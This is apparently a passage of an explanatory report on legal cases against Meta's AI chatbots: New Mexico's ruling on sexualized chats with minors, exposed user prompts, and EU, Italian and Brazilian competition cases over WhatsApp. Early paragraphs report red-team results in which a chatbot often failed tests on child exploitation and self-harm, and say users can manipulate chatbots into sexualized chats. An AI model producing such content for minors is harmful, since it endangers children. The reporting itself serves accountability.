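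At the trial in February 2026, the state showed jurors results from Meta's red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product break its rules. Axios reported that in the results, from June 2025, a chatbot product failed 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation; 63.6% of those on sex crimes, violent crime and hate; and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm. Damon McCoy, a New York University computer scientist who testified for the state, cited the figures in his testimony about Meta's chatbots and the danger they posed to minors.

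Meta replied that it had withheld the tested product because of these results and never released it. If so, the safety test worked as intended, and the figures don't describe the chatbots that teenagers were using. They would still indicate how much work it took to make a Meta chatbot safe, nearly two years after the first one came out. Either way, red-team testing uses hostile prompts, so its failure rate doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

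The judge did not settle the argument. When he came to write about chatbots he relied on a different witness.

### The order of 6 August 2026

The case had two parts. In March a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times by failing to properly inform young users about the risks of its platforms. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a trial without a jury on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, an old legal category that covers harms such as a factory polluting a town's air. He ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment.

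*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, deals with chatbots in only four of its 201 numbered paragraphs. The others are about recommendation systems that introduced adults to children, notifications, endless feeds, depression, lost sleep and overworked police. It is unclear how much of the $942 million, if any, is for chatbots. Meta said it would appeal.

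The court's one factual finding on chatbots, number 33, is that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extends to people using its chatbots "in a sexualized way". The finding rests on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots and about the danger to users under 18. Levine testified in May, after the jury had finished. The judge did not cite the Content Risk Standards, Zuckerberg's reported views or the red-team figures to support the finding.

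He noted that Meta had spent much of both trials explaining how persistently teenagers get around its safety tools. Yet on chatbots, he wrote, the company "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as instructed. He held that Meta should have expected malicious and mischievous use. This also answers Meta's complaint about the Journal's tests, since a teenager can manipulate a chatbot as well as a reporter can.

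The order has two parts:

- Meta must "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from "engaging in romantic or sexualized interactions with Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots".
- It must also stop adults there from using a chatbot "in a manner that simulates or discusses a sexualized or romantic interaction" with anyone under 18.

The rule for minors covers romance as well as sex, and 17-year-olds as well as 13-year-olds, so it is much stricter than the directions in the 2024 message. It also applies to the assistant, which Meta's January pause did not cover. The rule for adults matches what Sinha and Davis had argued for, but the word "discusses", read literally, might stop an adult from talking to Meta AI about abuse suffered in childhood, or a parent from asking how grooming works. The judge presumably did not intend that, and Meta or the state could ask him to clarify.

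The order has larger gaps. It applies to Facebook and Instagram but expressly excludes WhatsApp, because WhatsApp doesn't recommend strangers or harmful content to teenagers. That is a sensible reason to exempt WhatsApp from rules about recommendations, but it has no bearing on chatbots, and the Meta AI assistant is also available in WhatsApp.

A requirement to "prevent" certain replies is also hard to meet with a language model. Training and filters can make forbidden replies rare, but no developer has shown that it can rule them out entirely. The judge refused to appoint an independent monitor, so Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year, and the state must return to court if it thinks the company has failed to comply. The duties last five years, and that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

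Meta may argue on appeal that the order restricts speech. Biedscheid declined to restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendation algorithms, partly because he thought this might violate the First Amendment or Section 230. He did not discuss either law in the passage on chatbots. Section 230 probably helps Meta no more with the chatbot rules than it does in defamation cases. It is less clear whether the First Amendment would help, at least against the rule on what adults may discuss.

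### The settlements that followed

Twenty days after the judgment, Meta settled with most of the other states. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports a settlement of up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, with Texas settling separately for more than $1 billion. New Mexico was not part of the deal, and Florida refused to join. Meta denied liability.

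In *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), Torrez welcomed the agreement but regretted that it lacked his state's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". The terms described in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) include no such ban. They limit teenagers to two hours a day by default, block the apps overnight, hide like counts, ban cosmetic-surgery filters and require better age checks. They also exclude AI chatbots from the definition of rival services whose conduct can trigger tighter limits.

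The time limits may not reduce chatbot use much either. Messaging doesn't count towards the two hours and stays available at night. If Meta treats chats with AI characters as messaging, a teenager who has run out of time on Instagram could keep talking to a chatbot.

The age checks could help more, because any special treatment of teenagers fails when the software mistakes a teenager for an adult. Within a year, Meta must use methods that meet set error limits. With commercially available methods, no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17 may pass as adults. Biedscheid's own age-check measures, which he took largely from Meta's proposals and called "far from ideal or sufficient", set no such limits. The settling states therefore have stronger age checks than New Mexico but lack its ban on romantic chats with minors.

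It is unclear whether the Texas settlement ended Paxton's investigation of AI Studio. The terms that Klibanoff reported in *The Texas Tribune* cover age verification, time limits, notifications and night-time access, but not chatbots that pose as therapists. Settling a case about addictive design would not ordinarily end a separate one about false credentials, although a broadly worded release of claims could.

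The multistate agreement leaves a similar question open. It releases Meta from claims over the conduct the states had alleged but preserves claims from other state investigations. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, listed those investigations in a letter that is not attached to the judgment, and PPC Land does not identify them. On the day of the settlement, Weiser said that AI chatbots posed "a comparable concern" to social media, according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026). Torrez had already begun drafting a bill to extend New Mexico's child-safety rules to chatbots, which would bind other companies as well as Meta.

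## Exposed prompts and the WhatsApp competition cases

Meta AI's separate app had a public feed where some users posted private questions, apparently without realising it. Meta also built the assistant into WhatsApp, and in late 2025 it moved to shut rival assistants out of the messaging app. Competition authorities in Italy, the EU and Brazil intervened.

### The Discover feed

The app's Discover feed showed prompts that users had posted, along with the assistant's answers. To post a chat, a user pressed a share button, which brought up a preview, and then pressed a second button to publish it. Each post showed the user's profile name and picture. Many people had signed in with an Instagram account, so strangers could often identify them.

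In June 2025 reporters from Wired, TechCrunch and the BBC looked through the feed and found people asking about medical symptoms, tax evasion and legal trouble. Some posts contained home addresses or details of court cases, and some were voice recordings. Other users had photographed test questions and asked for the answers.

People could easily publish a chat without realizing it, because a conversation with a chatbot looks like a private message and the share button in most apps offers to send something to a friend or copy a link. TechCrunch reported that the app did not tell users where they were posting or what their privacy settings were. Meta replied that chats were private by default and that nothing reached the feed unless the user chose to post it. That appears to be true, but a user who doesn't know that a button makes a chat public has not really chosen to publish it. Some of the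 posts were probably jokes, and nobody has counted how many were accidents.

Later that month, Meta began warning people before they posted that prompts on the feed were visible to everyone, and advising them to leave out personal information. In September 2025, it replaced the feed in the app with Vibes, a stream of short AI-generated videos.

In July 2025, TechCrunch reported a software flaw, unrelated to the feed, that could expose prompts and answers users had not chosen to share. When a user edited a prompt, Meta's servers gave the prompt and its answer an identifying number. Sandeep Hodkasia, a security researcher, found that he could get another person's prompt and answer by changing the number in the request, because the servers did not check who was asking. The numbers were easy to guess, so an attacker could have collected many chats automatically. Hodkasia told Meta in December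 2024, and Meta fixed the flaw the next month, paid him $10,000 and said it had found no evidence of abuse.

### Italy's first complaint

Meta added the assistant to WhatsApp in Italy in March 2025 without asking users whether they wanted it. The assistant appeared as a button on the chat screen and in the search bar. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation that July.

European law allows a company to be dominant, which roughly means strong enough to act without worrying much about competitors or customers, but Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids it to abuse that position. One form of abuse is tying, in which a company refuses to supply a product people need unless they also take a second product, which then gains users for reasons besides its quality. The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, decided in 2004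 that Microsoft had done this by bundling a media player with Windows.

Italy's competition authority treats WhatsApp as the product people need and Meta AI as a product that comes with it. The authority also worried that the assistant would become more useful as it learned about its users, making it harder for them to leave. Meta answered that it was giving Italians a free choice of AI in an app they already knew. WhatsApp users can ignore the Meta AI button, so the harm would have to come from people habitually using the nearest assistant and never trying another, which is harder to prove than a lost sale.

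### The October 2025 terms

The case became much bigger when Meta changed the rules for the WhatsApp Business API, which connects companies' systems to WhatsApp. For example, when a customer messages an airline, WhatsApp passes the message to the airline's software, which can reply freely for the next 24 hours.

AI companies had found that they could offer whole assistants this way, as contacts in a user's chat list. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) recounts the history, drawing on the Commission's decision. Meta opened the connection to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. Luzia, an assistant from a Spanish start-up, arrived in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity. From November 2024, the companies paid nothing for their assistants' replies.

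On 15 October 2025 Meta barred AI providers from the API wherever AI was their "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary)" service. Meta would decide which services those were "in its sole discretion", according to the text that Gomes (2026) reproduces in *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*, from Brazil's competition case. An airline could still use a chatbot to answer questions about luggage, but ChatGPT had to leave WhatsApp, where Meta AI remained available. The ban applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026.

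Italy's authority widened its investigation in November to cover the new terms, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them while the case continued. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* notes that the measures also broadly prohibit changes that would "amplify the presence of Meta AI on WhatsApp to the detriment of competitors", the issue in the original complaint. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" but added an exception to its terms for users with Italian phone numbers.

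The Commission had opened its own case on 4 December 2025. The ban took effect in January across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), except in Italy. In February the Commission sent Meta its objections, which covered the same area, as the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) explained. One complainant said the speed of the national cases had exposed the Commission's delays, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*.

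### Why a fee could work as a ban

Meta then let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. It began charging in Italy on 16 February 2026. Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp* gives the rate there as €0.0572 for each message an assistant sent. On 4 March Meta announced the same approach for the rest of the area, with rates from €0.0490 to €0.1323 depending on the user's country.

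A fee of a few cents per message adds up because people send chatbots a lot of messages. The table shows what a provider would owe Meta for one user over a 30-day month if every answer fitted into a single message.

| Rate per message | 2 answers a day | 10 answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| €0.0490 (lowest) | €2.94 | €14.70 |
| €0.0572 (Italy) | €3.43 | €17.16 |
| €0.1323 (highest) | €7.94 | €39.69 |

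At the Italian rate, a service with 100,000 users who each got ten answers a day would owe about €1.7 million a month, on top of its own computing costs. It would owe more if it split its answers into several messages. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) gives the example of three messages sent in reply to one prompt, which incur three charges.

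A provider could write longer messages, limit free use or sell subscriptions. The figures for light users suggest that a paid assistant might survive, but a free one almost certainly would not. A free assistant would also compete with Meta AI, which is free and already in the app. Even if Meta charged its own assistant the same fee, the money would only move from one part of Meta to another.

Comparing AI providers with other businesses also weakens Meta's case. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta’s update* reports that the fee for AI providers in Brazil was $0.0625 a message, the same as Meta's rate for marketing messages. A shop pays that much because an advertisement may bring in a sale, but an AI provider usually earns nothing when its assistant explains a maths problem.

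On 15 April the Commission told Meta that the fee was, at first sight, equivalent to the ban. It also extended its case to Italy, as PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) reports. Meta then offered a month of free access from 13 May, during which the two sides would discuss commitments, binding promises that can end a case without a finding of guilt. On 9 June the Commission still ordered Meta to restore the terms in force before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days.

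Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". She gave no further details, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). The arithmetic supports her claim, at least for free assistants.

### The right to close a door once opened

In its order, the Commission objects that Meta refused rivals access to a system it had opened to them. Its theory does not involve tying, unlike Italy's first one.

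It first had to show dominance, and it found that Meta had, at first sight, been dominant in consumer communication apps across the area since at least January 2023. People use WhatsApp because the people they know use it, so they can't easily switch alone, and a new messaging app starts with no users for them to message.

Even a dominant company can normally refuse to share what it has built with rivals. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal is an abuse only under strict conditions, one being that the network is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. WhatsApp would be hard to call indispensable, because anyone can open ChatGPT in its own app or a browser.

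The Commission relied instead on *Android Auto*, a February 2025 judgment about Google's refusal to allow a car-charging app on its dashboard software. The Court held that access need not be indispensable when a company developed its platform for third parties to use. Meta had built the API for other businesses, and AI assistants had been using it for two and a half years. Schrepel, a competition-law scholar, searched 676 Commission decisions and found that only this decision cites *Android Auto*.

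Much of the legal dispute therefore depends on a new and little-tested rule. In *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the law firm Steptoe expected indispensability to be one of the decisive questions in the main investigation. The Commission later published its full reasoning, which states that "access does not need to be indispensable". If the EU courts reject that reading, the Commission's case will be much harder to make.

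Another concern is that companies will build less if they have to share. The Commission answered that Meta had already decided to invest and to grant access, so it could not now claim that access would weaken its incentives. This reasoning is good for WhatsApp but poor for future platforms, because a company that expects to lose the right to close a system, or to start charging for it, may never open it or may charge from the first day. Schrepel also points out that no earlier Commission order under Article 102 had set a price of zero, and that the decision leaves open what fee would be lawful.

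### The two tests for interim measures

Interim measures are binding orders that an authority imposes before it has finished investigating. To impose them, the Commission must show that there is an infringement at first sight and an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Meeting both tests does not prove that Meta broke the law, and the main investigation is still open.

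The Commission argued that the case was urgent because AI assistants are at an early stage, when small companies can still challenge large ones. If Meta AI won most WhatsApp users while the case was pending, a ruling years later might not reverse that. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said that slow action in earlier technology markets might have let dominant companies become entrenched.

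The argument is stronger for Luzia than for ChatGPT, which has a very large audience of its own and would survive without WhatsApp. Luzia told the Brazilian authority that WhatsApp was the main way Brazilians reached it, and a start-up in that position may not last through a long investigation.

The Commission rarely imposes interim measures. The order against Meta is only the second under the current regulation, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Steptoe notes that in 2001, under the older rules, the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, but the EU court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the legal reasoning and did not think the harm irreparable. The Commission later withdrew them.

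It could not easily have relied instead on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's newer law for the largest platforms. That law sets a fixed list of duties, none of which fits the case, according to Steptoe. The duty to open messaging services, for example, benefits rival messaging services, not AI assistants.

### Meta's objections

Meta set out its technical argument most fully in Brazil. It said that chatbots had placed unexpected demand on WhatsApp's systems and that their users needed support the business service was not set up to give. It also said that AI companies paid nothing. Meta charged businesses for sending marketing, order updates and login codes. It let them answer customers for free because it expected them to send paid messages too, which an assistant that only answers questions does not do.

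The complaint about payment is reasonable, because Meta had designed free replies for shops and airlines, and AI companies were using them to run an entire product. But it supports a fee that covers Meta's costs, and Meta began with a ban. The complaint about load is weaker, because Meta was willing to carry the same traffic once it could charge. Brazil's investigators also doubted that excluding every rival was proportionate while Meta kept offering its own assistant in the same app, and they wanted to know whether a milder rule would have worked.

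Meta's other main argument was that WhatsApp was not essential to rivals because they could reach people through their own apps and websites. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected this argument, along with the claims that technical pressure justified excluding rivals and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

After the June order, Meta told the Associated Press that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other huge companies use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Meta's complaint was partly misleading at the time, because ordinary businesses didn't pay for replies to customers either.

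It became more accurate on 1 October 2026, when Meta began charging all businesses for those replies. Ferraz (2026) reported in *Mudança de cobrança do WhatsApp levará empresas a rever estratégia de mensagens* that Brazilian companies would have to cut redundant messages as a result. The Commission's order keeps the older terms for AI assistants, so a European florist may now pay to answer a customer while OpenAI does not. Meta created that difference itself, months after the order, but the Commission will find it harder to defend free access for years if everyone else is paying. A single rate for all businesses would also be easier for Meta to justify than the special one it set for its competitors.

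### Where the cases stand

Meta appealed to the General Court of the European Union in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, and there is no sign that the court has suspended it. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

Meta appears to be complying on price. Its pricing page, updated on 15 October 2026, lists no charge for AI providers in Italy or the rest of the area since 13 May, though it doesn't show how well the access works. Meta has a strong reason to comply, because the Commission can fine it up to 10% of annual turnover for a breach and add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, the daily penalty could reach roughly $27 million.

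Under EU rules, a national authority can no longer apply Article 102 to conduct once the Commission opens proceedings over the same conduct, so Italy's dispute over access has probably passed to the Commission. The Italian tying complaint concerns the assistant's place inside WhatsApp, which the Commission's order does not address. Italy does not appear to have issued a final ruling on that complaint.

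Brazil's case began in November 2025 with a complaint from Luzia and Zapia, another assistant. The competition authority, CADE, suspended Meta's ban on 12 January 2026, three days before it was due to take effect. A federal court blocked the suspension later that month, but a judge reversed that decision on 3 March. The next day CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the suspension, finding that it only kept things as they had been.

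Meta responded with the fee of $0.0625 a message. In April CADE ruled that charging breached the order because the chatbots had previously operated without such charges. It upheld a fine of 250,000 reais (roughly $50,000) a day until Meta complied in full. Meta argued that the order only barred it from excluding chatbots and that the fee was commercially reasonable. Its October pricing page still listed charges for Brazil. The fine is a tiny fraction of what the Commission could impose, which may help explain why Meta stopped charging in Europe but not in Brazil. CADE has not yet decided whether the original ban broke Brazilian law.

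In October Meta also began allowing rival assistants on WhatsApp in Türkiye, without charging a fee. The ban remains elsewhere because Meta's terms allow general-purpose assistants on the API only where the law requires it. Meta AI therefore has no rival general-purpose assistants inside the app in India, WhatsApp's largest market.
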